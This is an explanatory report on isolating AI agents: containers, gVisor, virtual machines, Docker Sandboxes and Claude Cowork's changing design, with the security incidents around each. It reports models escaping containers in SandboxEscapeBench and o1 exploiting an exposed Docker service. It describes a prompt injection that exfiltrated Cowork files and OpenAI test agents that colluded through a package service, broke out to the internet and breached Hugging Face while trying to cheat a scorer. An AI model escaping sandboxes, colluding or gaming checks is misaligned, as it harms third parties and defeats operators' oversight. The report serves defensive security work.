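Alice can undo much of the benefit with one setting. For example, if the agent has to deploy the program, she may pass in a cloud key, and the agent can then do everything the key allows without leaving the container. Cohen and Fogel argue that a small virtual machine with cloud credentials inside is not meaningfully safer than a container with the same credentials, because isolation protects the host but doesn't protect what the operator puts in the sandbox.

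Some settings give the agent access to the Docker service, which effectively gives it administrator rights on the host, even if Alice's own account doesn't have them. The service normally runs as root, and anyone with access can use it to start a container that shares the host's entire disk. Docker therefore warns that only trusted users should control the service.

Running an agent as root inside the container creates a related risk. Docker can map the container's root user to an ordinary user on the host, which limits the harm if a process escapes, but this mapping is off by default. An agent that escapes from a default container may therefore have more rights on the host than it would have had in Alice's account.

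### gVisor and the containers behind claude.ai

gVisor, an open-source program, puts a second kernel between the container and the host. Its main component, the Sentry, runs as an ordinary program but behaves like Linux towards the software inside. If that software asks for its own process number, the Sentry answers from its own records and the host's kernel never sees the request. If the software reads a shared file, the Sentry may have to ask the host for the data, but it composes its own request and never passes the original one through.

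The developers of gVisor write that in an ordinary container, hostile code is "only one system call away from host compromise". They say an attacker would have to exploit both the Sentry and the host's kernel, which share no code, to break out of gVisor. They also wrote the Sentry in Go, which rules out many of the memory errors common in kernels written in C.

This design resembles a virtual machine, but gVisor doesn't have to reserve a fixed block of memory or start a full copy of Linux. However, programs can't use any kernel feature that the Sentry lacks, and some run more slowly. gVisor's *Security Model* lists attacks that the design does little to prevent, including side channels, through which code learns secrets from the behaviour of shared hardware. gVisor also doesn't restrict access that the container is meant to have, so an agent allowed to read a customer database can still read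 it under gVisor.

Anthropic uses gVisor for the short-lived containers in which claude.ai runs code. The containers run on Anthropic's servers and keep files for only one session, so the agent can't open files on the user's computer or leave behind a program that runs later. If it ruins a spreadsheet that the user uploaded, the user still has the original.

With this design, the company mainly had to protect its own systems and keep customers apart. It says most of the work before launch was conventional security engineering, such as configuring the network and checking how internal services identify each other. It focused its reviews on these newer parts because gVisor and seccomp had already withstood years of attacks.

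Deleting the container doesn't undo everything the agent did. For example, Claude.ai can send messages through connectors, and deleting the container doesn't unsend them. Anthropic also warns that a planted instruction can survive in a product's memory and load again in a later session, so operators who rely on short-lived containers need to know what their product stores outside the container.

In this pattern, the agent has no lasting workspace. For a software project that takes weeks, the user would have to upload the files and rebuild the tools in every session, so the pattern is better suited to a one-off task such as making a chart.

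### The argument that a container is not a security boundary

Cohen and Fogel state flatly that containers aren't security boundaries. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) takes a milder view, that the separation in standard containers is generally too weak to be a strong boundary by itself. Microsoft makes a similar distinction for Windows. As raesene (2022), in *PCI Kubernetes Section9 Runtime Security*, reports, the company counts only containers with hypervisor isolation as a security boundary, and not those that merely isolate processes. (A hypervisor is the software that runs virtual machines.)

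The case against relying on containers for agents runs as follows.

1. All the containers on a host share its kernel, so a process that takes control of the kernel controls the host.
2. Researchers keep finding flaws in the kernel, and in the software that creates containers, that make this possible.
3. Agents can find and exploit such flaws.
4. A container is therefore not enough to keep a capable agent away from something valuable on the host.

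Ordinary Docker containers share the host's kernel by design, but some products sold as containers do not. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) reports that large hosting companies typically use gVisor or small virtual machines, while open-source agents and tools on programmers' own machines mostly use standard Docker. The argument about the shared kernel therefore applies mainly to agents that people run themselves.

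It is also unclear how much the shared kernel reduces safety. Hansen Partnership's *Measuring the Horizontal Attack Profile of Nabla Containers*, an older post by a kernel developer, complained that people were debating which technology felt safer because nobody had measured the difference. More recent measurements, such as Andronchik and Lokhmakov's counts of reachable kernel features, haven't settled the question. *SideKernel* (2026) accepts that containers isolate code less well than small virtual machines, but says the comparison is harder for other mechanisms that share a kernel, such as Seatbelt.

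### Flaws that keep returning

Two serious Linux flaws became public within about two weeks in spring 2026. One of them, Copy Fail, had been in the kernel since 2017 and affected most versions of Linux. A researcher found it with the help of AI. In *“Copy Fail” Linux kernel LPE and container escape* (2026), the University of Toronto told administrators on 30 April to patch container hosts as soon as possible.

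Another flaw, Dirty Frag, followed on 7 May. The Record reports that both flaws gave anyone with a basic account full control of the computer and allowed escapes from containers. The researcher behind Dirty Frag published working attack code after the collapse of an embargo meant to give vendors time to prepare.

Both flaws involved the page cache, the copies of files that the kernel keeps in memory and that all containers on a host share. A security specialist at Bugcrowd, which organises searches for software flaws, named three places especially exposed to Copy Fail: containers in which AI agents run shell commands, shared Kubernetes clusters (Kubernetes manages containers across many machines), and build servers that run code from strangers (InfoQ, 2026).

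Docker's documentation calls its containers "by default, quite secure", and two bad weeks aren't enough to disprove that. An administrator who installs updates promptly closes known flaws soon after they are disclosed, and many kernel flaws can't be exploited from inside a container with few privileges. But Copy Fail was exploitable for about nine years before anyone could patch it, and operators can't know what other undisclosed flaws the kernel contains.

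### How SandboxEscapeBench tests agents

The best evidence on whether agents can exploit such flaws comes from SandboxEscapeBench, which researchers at the University of Oxford and AISI released in March 2026. A successful escape would be dangerous, so they put each container inside a virtual machine with no known flaws. A model that gets out of the container is then still inside the virtual machine. To succeed, the model must submit a secret text stored in a file in the virtual machine, outside the container.

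The researchers give the model a shell in the container and tell it to escape, but they don't tell it which weakness they planted. The 18 scenarios cover three layers.

- Orchestration (4 scenarios) concerns the software that manages many containers, for example an account with more rights than it needs.
- The runtime layer (8 scenarios) covers the software that creates containers and the settings it uses, such as access to the Docker service.
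- The kernel layer (6 scenarios) includes several published kernel flaws and a container that can see the host's processes.

Marchand and colleagues first tested nine models, five times on each scenario. Each attempt had a budget of 2.5 million tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Soon afterwards they tested four newer models with 100 million tokens per attempt. The table shows the success rates of four of the 13 models, with scenarios grouped by how long an experienced security professional would need to complete them.

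| Difficulty | Expert's time | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.5 (newer) | Claude Mythos Preview (newer) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (3 scenarios) | Under 10 minutes | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 (3 scenarios) | 10–30 minutes | 100% | 100% | 87% | 100% |
| 3 (7 scenarios) | 30 minutes to 2 hours | 41% | 41% | 66% | 86% |
| 4 (2 scenarios) | 30 minutes to 1 hour | 0% | 0% | 0% | 30% |
| 5 (3 scenarios) | 1–2 hours | 0% | 14% | 47% | 87% |
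| All 18 | | 49% | 52% | 64% | 84% |

In March, AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* reported that models often escaped through common misconfigurations but none had solved the hardest scenarios. The updated paper's detailed results list two successful level 5 runs by Opus 4.5, though its main text still reports none. Either way, the models originally tested rarely got past level 3. Smaller models did much worse, with overall success rates of 18% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 10% for GPT-5-nano.

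That limit lasted about two months. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026 but considered too dangerous to release, solved every scenario at least once. It had 40 times the token budget of the original models, so some of the gain shown in the table comes from the larger budget rather than the model. None of the tested models dates from the second half of 2026.

### What the budget and the failures add

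In the original tests, multiplying the token budget by a given factor raised the average success rate by a roughly constant amount. An operator who tests a container with a small budget and sees no escape has therefore learned little about what a longer attempt would achieve. Many attempts cost about a dollar, so an attacker could afford to try repeatedly.

Some runs included a hint that named the flaw. With fewer than about 100,000 tokens, hints helped both GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 considerably, which suggests that finding the flaw was the main obstacle early on. With more tokens, Opus 4.5 still solved about twice as many hard tasks with a hint, but hints hardly helped GPT-5.

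A low score doesn't always mean that a model lacks the skill. GPT-5.2 succeeded in 27% of its runs, well below the older GPT-5. In 92% of its failures it stopped before its budget ran out, and in nearly half of its runs its output resembled a refusal, often with a request for authorisation. Marchand and colleagues suggest that changes in training may have weakened its skills as an agent, but the early stops make it hard to tell whether it was unable to do the tasks or was refusing. Operators can't rely on a model to refuse, because a different prompt or a newer model might remove that behaviour.

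Mythos Preview's 14 failures are also a misleading sign of safety. Each attempt left the sandbox unresponsive. The researchers rightly count these runs as failures, since a crash ends the agent's work and may alert somebody. But on a real host, a kernel crash would also stop every other container, so a failed escape could still do damage.

The models also found four ways out that the researchers hadn't planned. Two used default login details left on the surrounding virtual machine, which were unrelated to the container's own limits. An agent can leave some containers by using a service it can reach over the network.

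### How far the results carry

All six scenarios at levels 1 and 2 involve unsafe settings, such as a shared system folder or excessive capabilities. They provide little evidence about the risks of shared kernels, because an operator can make similar mistakes with a virtual machine. Docker notes that nothing prevents someone from sharing a host's root file system with a virtual machine. The operator can fix such mistakes without switching to a different technology.

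The evidence for the shared-kernel argument comes mainly from the harder SandboxEscapeBench scenarios that use kernel flaws, all of which vendors fixed years ago. These scenarios show that the best models can take over an unpatched host by exploiting a published flaw. The benchmark doesn't measure whether a model could discover a new flaw in an up-to-date kernel or cover gVisor or attempts to break out of a virtual machine.

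For a real deployment, the chance of an escape is a product of three things:

chance of escape = chance that a usable weakness exists × chance that the agent tries × chance that it succeeds

The researchers planted a weakness in every container and told the model to escape. Their success rates therefore mostly estimate how often a model can exploit an existing weakness when it tries. An agent fixing a spreadsheet in a well-configured, patched container is much less likely to escape than the table suggests.

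An agent might still try to break out of its container. Marchand and colleagues describe a 2024 case in which OpenAI's o1, during a hacking exercise, found a Docker service exposed by mistake on the test machine and used it to read protected files. Nobody had made that machine a target, but o1's task was to look for weaknesses. An agent doing office work has less reason to look for them, unless an attacker plants instructions in something it reads.

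A container therefore isn't enough for a capable agent that handles untrusted material on a host with something worth stealing. The case for stronger isolation is much weaker when the agent works on trusted files on a machine that holds nothing else, where the most likely damage is an accidental deletion. Marchand and colleagues recommend treating plain Docker as insufficient by default. They cite the NCSC's advice to make hypervisor isolation the minimum and run the container inside a virtual machine. The container then removes privileges the agent doesn't need, and an agent that escapes through the container's kernel is still inside the virtual machine.

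## Agents in virtual machines

An agent that works inside a virtual machine can install programs, change system settings and act as administrator without altering the user's computer. But most jobs involve some of the user's files, so the computer has to share folders with the virtual machine. The folder-sharing software has failed in at least two products.

### How the hypervisor separates guest and host

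The hypervisor gives each guest some of the processor's time and a region of memory. The guest's programs run directly on the real processor, so most run nearly as fast as they would on the host. The processor checks each memory access against a table that only the hypervisor can change, so the guest cannot address memory outside its own region.

The guest also needs a disk and a network connection. The host supplies these as virtual devices, which are programs that imitate hardware. An agent's command uses one of these devices when it opens a file on the guest's disk.

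1. The command makes a system call to the guest's kernel.
2. The guest's kernel works out where the file lies on the virtual disk and requests that part of it.
3. A program on the host receives the request and reads the data from one large file, which holds the guest's entire disk.
4. The program returns the data to the guest's kernel, which passes it to the command.

The host's kernel never receives the command's own system call. In an ordinary container, it would.

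A flaw in the guest's kernel therefore doesn't expose the host by itself. Hostile code that exploits one can become root in the guest, read everything there and switch off any limit that the guest's kernel enforces. But it can still use only the guest's memory and virtual devices. To get further, it needs a second flaw, in the hypervisor or a virtual device, or an opening that somebody left. This extra step matters because kernel flaws are common. One security company counted 5,976 new Linux kernel vulnerabilities since the start of 2026, according to Cybernews' *Onslaught of Linux kernel bugs forces cyber pros to rethink security boundaries*.

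The weak point in this design is the virtual devices. They are implemented by a program on the host that processes requests from a guest that may be hostile, so a bug in that code can give the guest access to whatever the program can reach.

### Full virtual machines and microVMs

A full virtual machine imitates an ordinary PC, with many kinds of device and a complete operating system that starts its usual background services. A microVM has only a few virtual devices and a small guest system, so it starts faster, uses less memory, and gives an attacker inside it less device software to exploit.

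Claude Cowork originally used a full virtual machine running Ubuntu, a general-purpose version of Linux, with four processor cores, about 3.8 GiB of memory and two 10 GB disk partitions. These figures come from Claude's own description of its environment, as summarised in BestHub's *How the Django Co‑founder Used Claude to Reverse‑Engineer Its Own Sandbox*. Four such machines using all their memory would need about 15 GiB, nearly all the memory of a 16 GB laptop. This is a problem for a programmer who wants several agents working at once, though it hardly matters to someone who runs only one. A full virtual machine is still the better choice for an agent that needs a complete desktop or unusual hardware support.

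### Docker Sandboxes

Docker now sells a product that gives each coding agent its own microVM. Docker's *Isolation layers* explains that the agent runs as an ordinary user in the guest but can become root at any time. Docker relies on the hypervisor to contain the agent, not on permissions inside the guest. The agent would gain little by exploiting a flaw in the guest's kernel, because it can already do almost anything in the guest.

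Each guest also has its own Docker service, so the agent's Docker commands create containers inside the guest and cannot reach the host's more powerful service. The agent can therefore do work that a process sandbox often blocks, such as building a container image and testing a program inside it.

Docker's president, Mark Cavage, argues in TechTarget's *NanoClaw AI agents find a home in Docker Sandboxes* that "agents break the container model". He says people normally build a container, ship it and leave it unchanged while it runs, but an agent starts by installing packages and modifying files. Cavage has a product to sell, and agents can install packages in a container too. His point is stronger for jobs that need databases and other containers, which are awkward to run inside a container without weakening its isolation.

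The guest still has several connections to the host.

- Programs in the guest can put text on the host's clipboard, though they can't read text that is already there. Docker advises users to check the clipboard before they paste anything after running untrusted code.
- MCP servers that the user installs locally run on the host, outside the microVM.
- The user's SSH keys stay on the host, but by default any program in the guest can ask the host to log in or sign data with them.

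API keys also stay outside the guest, and a proxy on the host adds them to outgoing requests. In November 2026, Docker fixed a flaw in this setup that could let keys reach unapproved destinations even if no code escaped the microVM, according to PCQuest's *AI API keys at risk*.

Stopping a sandbox leaves the guest's disk intact, so a hostile program that the agent installed can still be there after a restart. Only deleting the sandbox removes the program.

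### How Claude Cowork's design changed

Anthropic launched Cowork in January 2026. The user picks a folder, and the agent works on the files in it, for example by turning screenshots into a spreadsheet of expenses (Axios, *Anthropic's Claude advances on more office worker tasks*, 2026). Cowork has had three architectures since launch.

| | Everything in the guest | Harness on the host | Cloud sessions |
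|---|---|---|---|
| Where does the harness run? | In a virtual machine on the user's computer | Directly on the user's computer | On Anthropic's servers |
| Where does the agent's code run? | In the same virtual machine | In a virtual machine on the user's computer | On Anthropic's servers |
| Which of the user's local files can the agent reach? | The chosen folder and a settings folder | The folders the user has connected | The connected folders, while the desktop app is online |
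| What keeps it out of other files? | The virtual machine | The virtual machine for code, and the app's own checks for file tools | The app's own checks |

The first version put the whole agent in the guest. Felix, an Anthropic engineer who works on Cowork, wrote on the forum Hacker News that many users' problems are easiest to solve by writing a small program. The company wanted Claude to do this on a computer separate from the user's, so that it could set the machine up freely. He also wanted "hard guarantees at the boundary", which he said other kinds of sandbox couldn't provide to the same degree.

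In this version, the agent could reach the chosen folder, the settings folder and approved network destinations. It could reach more through connectors if the user turned them on. The user's credentials stayed in the host's password store. Unlike in Claude Code, no program outside the guest could grant exceptions, which Anthropic considers an advantage.

The drawback was that if the virtual machine failed to start, Cowork stopped working altogether, and the agent couldn't help the user find out why. Anthropic therefore moved the harness onto the host and left only code execution in the guest. Anthropic's *Claude Cowork desktop architecture overview* explains that if the guest won't start in this second version, Claude can still answer, fetch web pages and edit files, but shell commands return a message that the workspace is unavailable.

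Local MCP servers also moved to the host. They were hard to audit inside the guest and tended to break when Anthropic updated it. Some could not run in the guest at all because they had to work with other programs on the host, such as a database.

The virtual machine still limits the files and network destinations available to the agent's code, which is why Anthropic says that moving the harness had "minimal security impact". But the file tools and web fetches now run on the host, where only the app's permission checks limit them. The app runs as the logged-in user, so a mistake in those checks could expose everything in the user's account. Anthropic wrote the checks itself, and components of that kind have failed it before, so the change looks less minor than the company suggests.

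By October 2026, new Claude Cowork sessions ran in the cloud by default. On the Pro and Max plans, only tasks that users started on their computer before 6 October still run locally. Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview* describes a temporary sandbox for each session, which Anthropic deletes when the session ends. The overview doesn't specify whether the sandbox is a virtual machine. The sandbox can't contact private addresses on a company's network, and a proxy outside the sandbox filters all its outgoing traffic. The access tokens it holds expire within hours.

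When a cloud session needs a file on the user's computer, it sends a request to the desktop app, which checks the request against the user's permissions. The app can also pass on requests that involve the user's browser. If the computer is off, the agent can't reach it, but the rest of the agent's work continues.

The overview doesn't explain why Anthropic moved sessions to the cloud. The agent's code no longer runs on the user's machine as a result, so an escape from its sandbox would endanger Anthropic's systems first. But any local file the agent opens now goes to Anthropic's servers for processing, which some companies may not allow.

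### Shared folders

A shared folder deliberately lets an agent reach files outside the virtual machine. When the agent edits a file there, it changes the user's real file, and the hypervisor does not prevent bad edits. Both products therefore offer several ways to share files.

| Way of sharing | Product | What the agent can do to the user's files | What remains at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shared folder | Docker Sandboxes | Nothing | Only the agent's own work |
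| Read-only | Both | Read them | Secrets in the folder |
| Clone mode | Docker Sandboxes | Read them and edit a separate copy | Secrets in the folder |
| Read and write, without deleting | Cowork | Read, add and change them | Secrets, and the contents of any file it overwrites |
| Read and write | Both | Anything, including deletion | Everything in the folder |

Blocking deletion helps protect files from a careless clean-up, but an agent that can write to a document can still replace all its text, so users of that mode need a backup as much as anyone else.

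Clone mode is for software projects that use Git. The agent works on its own copy of the project inside the virtual machine, and its changes reach the real project only when the user fetches and merges them. Docker warns that the agent can still read every file in the project folder, including files the programmer has told Git to ignore, such as a settings file containing passwords.

A symbolic link in a shared folder can give an agent access to files outside that folder. The link is a small file that points to another location, so one named `notes` could lead to the user's private keys. Anthropic points out that the software must follow a link to its real destination before it checks whether the agent may go there. If it checks first, it approves the harmless name and then opens the private file.

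A hard link is a second name for the same file, not a pointer to another path. If Alice's shared folder contains a hard link to a letter stored elsewhere, an agent with write access can change the letter under both names. Docker's access rules don't block this because they apply only to the name inside the folder. Sharing a folder without hard links avoids the problem, and clone mode prevents the agent from writing to the original files through them.

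Files the agent wrote can also do harm after it has finished. Pillar Security's researchers found process sandboxes that failed because trusted programs outside them ran files the agent had written. A virtual machine has the same weakness wherever it shares a writable folder. Docker's examples of such files include build scripts, code editor settings and Git hooks, which are scripts that Git runs when the programmer saves a new version of the project. Hooks are easy to miss because Git doesn't include them in its list of changes. Docker advises users to review the agent's files before running anything, as they would a proposed change from an untrusted stranger. An office worker may find that harder than a programmer would, because few people would think to check a spreadsheet for hidden code when their own assistant made it.

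### The July 2026 Cowork escape

On 23 July 2026, the security firm Accomplish AI disclosed that a local Claude Cowork session on a Mac could read and write files outside the folder connected to it. After the researchers connected one folder to a new session and sent one short message, the agent reached the rest of the Mac without a permission prompt, according to The Hacker News' *Claude Cowork Flaw Could Let AI Agent Escape Its VM* (2026). It could open anything the logged-in user could, including SSH keys and cloud credentials. The firm estimated that about 500,000 people who ran local sessions on Macs had been exposed.

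The escape depended on two conditions. First, the guest's kernel had a known flaw that let an ordinary user become root, which Linux developers had fixed in mid-June, according to Techzine's *Claude Cowork escapes from virtual machine*. Second, Cowork gave the guest read and write access to the Mac's entire disk, in a place that only the guest's root user could see.

The second condition turned an ordinary guest flaw into a serious one. Anthropic had written that only the chosen folder and the settings folder on the host were visible in the guest. According to Accomplish AI, this was true only for ordinary users in the guest. The guest's kernel hid the rest of the host's disk from them, so code that took over the kernel could reach all of it. The hypervisor didn't fail, because the host had already shared the files with the guest.

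The researchers sent the message themselves, so their test shows what a session could reach but doesn't measure how often an agent would try. An outside attacker would first have to get the agent to follow a planted instruction.

According to The Hacker News, Anthropic closed the report as "informative" and issued no fix. The next version of Cowork ran sessions in the cloud by default, which avoids the problem, but people who kept running them locally were still exposed.

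Accomplish AI recommended sharing only the folders that the user has connected, or at least making the rest of the disk read-only. Sharing only those folders is much better, since an agent could still read the user's keys from a read-only disk. The firm also recommended restricting which kernel operations ordinary users in the guest can request. Oren Yomtov, its principal security researcher, doesn't think faster updates are enough, because similar kernel flaws appear regularly: "You're structurally one bug behind, all the time." His argument supports Docker's approach of assuming that the agent is already root in the guest.

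### File-sharing flaws in Docker Sandboxes

Docker's approach doesn't help if the sharing software on the host makes a mistake, which happened twice within two months.

In August 2026, Docker disclosed that some folders users attached as read-only were still writable. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-18171* (2026) explains that the guest's software applied the read-only rule but the host's software didn't. Code without special rights in the guest could change files the user meant to protect. The flaw affected versions 0.35.0 to 0.38.0.

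Two more serious flaws followed in September. In both, software on the host followed symbolic links that hostile code in the guest had set up. One affected Macs and let the guest read or change any file that the program running the virtual machine could. Intruder's *CVE-2026-77179* (2026) rates its severity 9.4 out of 10 and says it could have let an attacker run code on the host. The other exposed sockets, through which programs on the same computer exchange data. Docker fixed both in version 0.42.0, and The Hacker News' *Critical Docker Sandboxes Flaw Lets Malicious Guest Code Read and Modify macOS* (2026) reports no known attacks using them. Docker advised users who couldn't update to use clone mode with no other writable folders, according to Security NEXT's *隔離実行環境「Docker Sandboxes」に複数脆弱性* (2026).

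These flaws were in the software that carries files and messages between guest and host, and none of them broke the separation of memory between the two. An attacker could exploit the September flaws without also finding a flaw in the guest's kernel. A virtual machine gives much more protection to someone who shares nothing with it than to someone who shares a writable project folder, even if both use the same product.

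### What security staff can't see

Many companies install endpoint detection and response (EDR) software on employees' computers to monitor running programs and file changes for signs of an attack. If an agent in the user's own account downloads known malware and runs it, the EDR software may detect and stop it. If the agent does this in a virtual machine, EDR software on the host can monitor only the hypervisor's process. Anthropic says companies raised this issue when evaluating Cowork, and that the isolation that contains Claude also keeps the security software out.

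As a partial remedy, Anthropic lets administrators export event logs. Anthropic admits that this isn't live monitoring, because administrators retrieve the logs after the event. By default, the exports also leave out the user's prompts and the names of the tools the agent used, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Top 6 Claude Cowork Security Risks to Watch*. An investigator might learn when a session was active but not what the user asked for.

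In June 2026, Cowork's activity was missing from Anthropic's audit logs and from its Compliance API, which companies use to retrieve records of how their staff use Claude. By October, Anthropic listed Cowork as covered by the Compliance API. Those records can help a company reconstruct an incident, but its EDR software can't use them to stop a hostile program while it runs.

An attacker who is already on the computer could also hide in the guest. In July 2026, the security company Armadin showed that a program running on a Windows machine could take control of Cowork's virtual machine and remove its network restrictions. SiliconANGLE's *Armadin details full sandbox escape in Claude Cowork but Anthropic disputes risk* (2026) reports that Anthropic had told Armadin in March that this wasn't a security issue, because the attacker must already be able to run code on the host. Such an attacker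 can usually read the user's files anyway, so Anthropic is right that the flaw adds little access, but the attacker's program could use it to run where EDR software can't watch it.

A separate flaw in Cowork on Macs could have made the hiding place permanent. Before starting the virtual machine, Cowork checked that the file holding the guest's system was present and had the right version label, but not whether anyone had altered it. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-7574*, a program already running as the user could change that file so that its own code ran every time the guest started. Rapid7's *CVE-2026-7574* (2026) advises upgrading to a version later than 1.2278.0.

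A company that builds its own virtual machines can install monitoring software inside each guest. This restores most of the company's visibility into what the agent does, although an agent with root access in the guest may be able to switch the software off. Customers can't do this with Cowork's cloud sessions, because the sessions run entirely on Anthropic's servers, where the customer's EDR software can't observe them.

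## Network access, credentials and connected services

Suppose Alice's coding agent runs in a virtual machine that shares no folders with her laptop, but has an internet connection and a token for her company's cloud storage. The hypervisor keeps the agent's code away from the files on her laptop, but it can't stop the agent from deleting everything in the company's storage. The deletion happens on the provider's machines, and the provider carries out any request with a valid token.

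What an agent can do on other machines depends on which destinations its requests can reach, which credentials those requests carry, and which outside services act on its behalf.

### Four network settings

An operator can give an agent's environment one of four kinds of network access.

- No network: the environment can't contact other machines.
- Egress allow-list: a filter lets requests through to listed destinations and usually checks nothing else about them.
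- Inspecting proxy: all traffic passes through a program that reads each request and can refuse it because of the account, operation or data involved. Most web traffic is encrypted, so the proxy has to decrypt each request before checking it.
- Open internet: the environment can contact any public address.

In a hypothetical example, an agent needs a package registry (a site where programmers download software) and a cloud storage service. The operator has put both on the allow-list. The inspecting proxy uses the same list and also requires every storage request to carry the user's own token.

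| What the agent tries to do | No network | Allow-list | Inspecting proxy | Open internet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Download a package from the registry | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Send a file to an unknown server | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Upload a file to a stranger's storage account, with the stranger's key | Fails | Succeeds | Fails | Succeeds |
| Delete the user's stored files, with the user's token | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |

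The proxy could also refuse deletions, but only if the operator thinks to add that rule. The proxy needs rules for each service, and someone has to update them when the service changes. It handles decrypted passwords and documents, so a flaw in the proxy could expose them.

An allow-list may include destinations that the operator did not add. GitLab, whose software hosts code projects, always lets its sandboxed Duo agents contact four destinations: the local machine, the host that runs the container, the customer's GitLab site and the service that directs the agents' work. Even if an organisation approves nothing else, the agent can still contact programs on the host and use functions of the GitLab site.

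A project can add allowed network destinations in a configuration file. GitLab reads this file only from the project's default branch, so an agent that edits it on another branch gains no access until someone merges the change. But if the sandbox can't start, the agent's job normally runs without the sandbox or its network rules, with only a warning in the job's log. GitLab has since added a setting that makes such jobs fail, although it can't guarantee isolation for projects that supply their own container images.

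### How Cowork's files reached another customer's account

The file leak that an outside researcher found in Claude Cowork happened entirely through an approved destination. Anthropic describes the sequence.

1. A malicious file in the user's workspace contained hidden instructions and an API key for the attacker's own Anthropic account.
2. The agent read the file, followed the instructions and opened other files in the workspace.
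3. It sent those files to Anthropic's Files API, a service that stores files, using the attacker's key.
4. The network filter found Anthropic's API on its list and let the request through.
5. The API stored the files in the account that the key belonged to.

The filter checked the address but not the key, which determined which customer received the files. The attacker could therefore get the files without stealing a credential or breaking out of the virtual machine.

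Cowork doesn't work without Anthropic's API, so Anthropic kept the API on the list and added a proxy inside the virtual machine. The proxy intercepts traffic to the API and passes only requests carrying the session's own token. It rejects a request with the attacker's key, even though the destination is approved. It also blocks request headers that could make Anthropic's servers fetch material from elsewhere for the agent.

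Anthropic's servers couldn't make the same check, because the request they receive when Cowork uploads a file with the attacker's key looks the same as an ordinary upload by the attacker. Only the virtual machine has information showing that the request came from somebody else's session. But code that gains root access inside the guest may be able to interfere with a proxy running there. A proxy on the host could apply the same rule more safely, as long as all the guest's traffic to the API went through it.

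Allowing access to Anthropic's API had also allowed uploads to any Anthropic account, so the company now assumes that adding an address to an allow-list permits every function available there.

Reviewing an allow-list therefore means checking what an agent could do at each address, as well as whether the company behind it is reputable. A package registry may let people publish software as well as download it, and a code-hosting site usually lets them post comments, create projects and run automated jobs. Shortening the list doesn't help if one address provides both the function an agent needs and the one an attacker wants. The fix to Cowork dealt with one function of one service. For other approved services, the operator has to set separate rules or accept what the agent could do there.

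Some services can also forward an agent's requests to other destinations. GitLab warns that if an agent takes over an approved service, it also gains that service's connections. This happened to OpenAI in July 2026.

### A package service as the route to the internet

OpenAI ran ExploitGym, a test of whether AI models can find and exploit software flaws. Each agent worked in an isolated environment with tools such as a shell. The agent had no direct internet access and no permission to communicate with other agents, but it could install software from Artifactory, a package service that OpenAI hosted internally. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), Artifactory had internet access so it could download packages.

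OpenAI ran the evaluation with reduced safeguards because it wanted to measure everything the models could do. According to its technical report, the models ran without the cyber safeguards, system prompts and automatic review that it uses in its products. OpenAI also didn't run its monitors of the models' written reasoning, or chain of thought, during these tests.

The agents misused Artifactory by leaving messages in it for one another and exploiting flaws in it to reach the internet. OpenAI's network controls had blocked an agent's direct attempt to connect, but they let Artifactory connect because it needed to fetch packages.

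METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that agents could exchange messages through Artifactory, a package repository, without breaking into anything. The minimal permissions needed to install packages were enough, because Artifactory isn't designed to keep its users' activity separate. OpenAI had isolated the agents' environments but connected all of them to the same Artifactory service.

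METR also counted how many agents took part.

- OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents.
- About 1,200 used the message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files.
- About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release. GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5%, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary of the same work.

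The investigators' figures are approximate because they had six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to read more than a thousand very long transcripts. They didn't investigate how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, so the account of those safeguards comes only from the company.

No person had directed the agents to attack Hugging Face. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the test's scorer worked, so that they could cheat without failing. Many of their tasks may have had no solution. OpenAI reports that 93% of the tasks they discussed on the message board were among 198 that none of its models had solved. The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. The scorer didn't make the check they were trying to defeat, so the attack didn't improve their scores.

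OpenAI had earlier warnings. An internal team noticed the messages and some forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June, staff traced suspicious network activity to an ExploitGym run but decided the run could continue. On 5 July, after heavy use brought Artifactory down, staff discovered that agents had gained administrator access to it. OpenAI closed the routes it knew about, removed the credential many agents shared, and resumed testing on 7 July. The next day, agents reached the internet again through a different flaw in Artifactory. As long as the agents could connect to Artifactory and Artifactory could connect to the internet, each repair worked only until the agents found another flaw.

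### What OpenAI changed, and the September gap

OpenAI's later changes address this path more directly. The company now bars high-risk workloads from "direct or transitive" internet access, where transitive means through another system. It is isolating, restricting or replacing the services those workloads can still use. High-risk code must run in virtual-machine sandboxes, with one set of network controls around each sandbox and an independent set around the wider cluster of machines.

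OpenAI also extended its monitoring. Staff are supposed to pause a run if they can't show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is a false alarm. The company says its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It also found that the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's usual harness and system prompt. Both results are OpenAI's own, and it had improved its monitors with hindsight from the incident, but they still suggest that the reduced safeguards contributed a great deal to the breach.

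On 20 September, despite the new controls, an agent in a training run reached a public chatbot from an environment that was supposed to be offline. The agent's web traffic went to a stored copy of the web, and a proxy blocked its direct attempt to contact the chatbot. But the environment's Domain Name System (DNS) service, which looks up the addresses of websites, could still reach the public internet, according to Rediff's *OpenAI Halts AI Model Training Over Internet Access Breach* (2026). OpenAI admitted that its safety case had "assumed that the model could not access the live internet".

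The agent sent at least 20 queries. The Straits Times' *OpenAI sandbox failure allows AI agent to gain internet access* reports that a reviewer acknowledged the monitoring alert within three minutes, but the run didn't stop automatically as it should have. Someone stopped it by hand more than two hours later.

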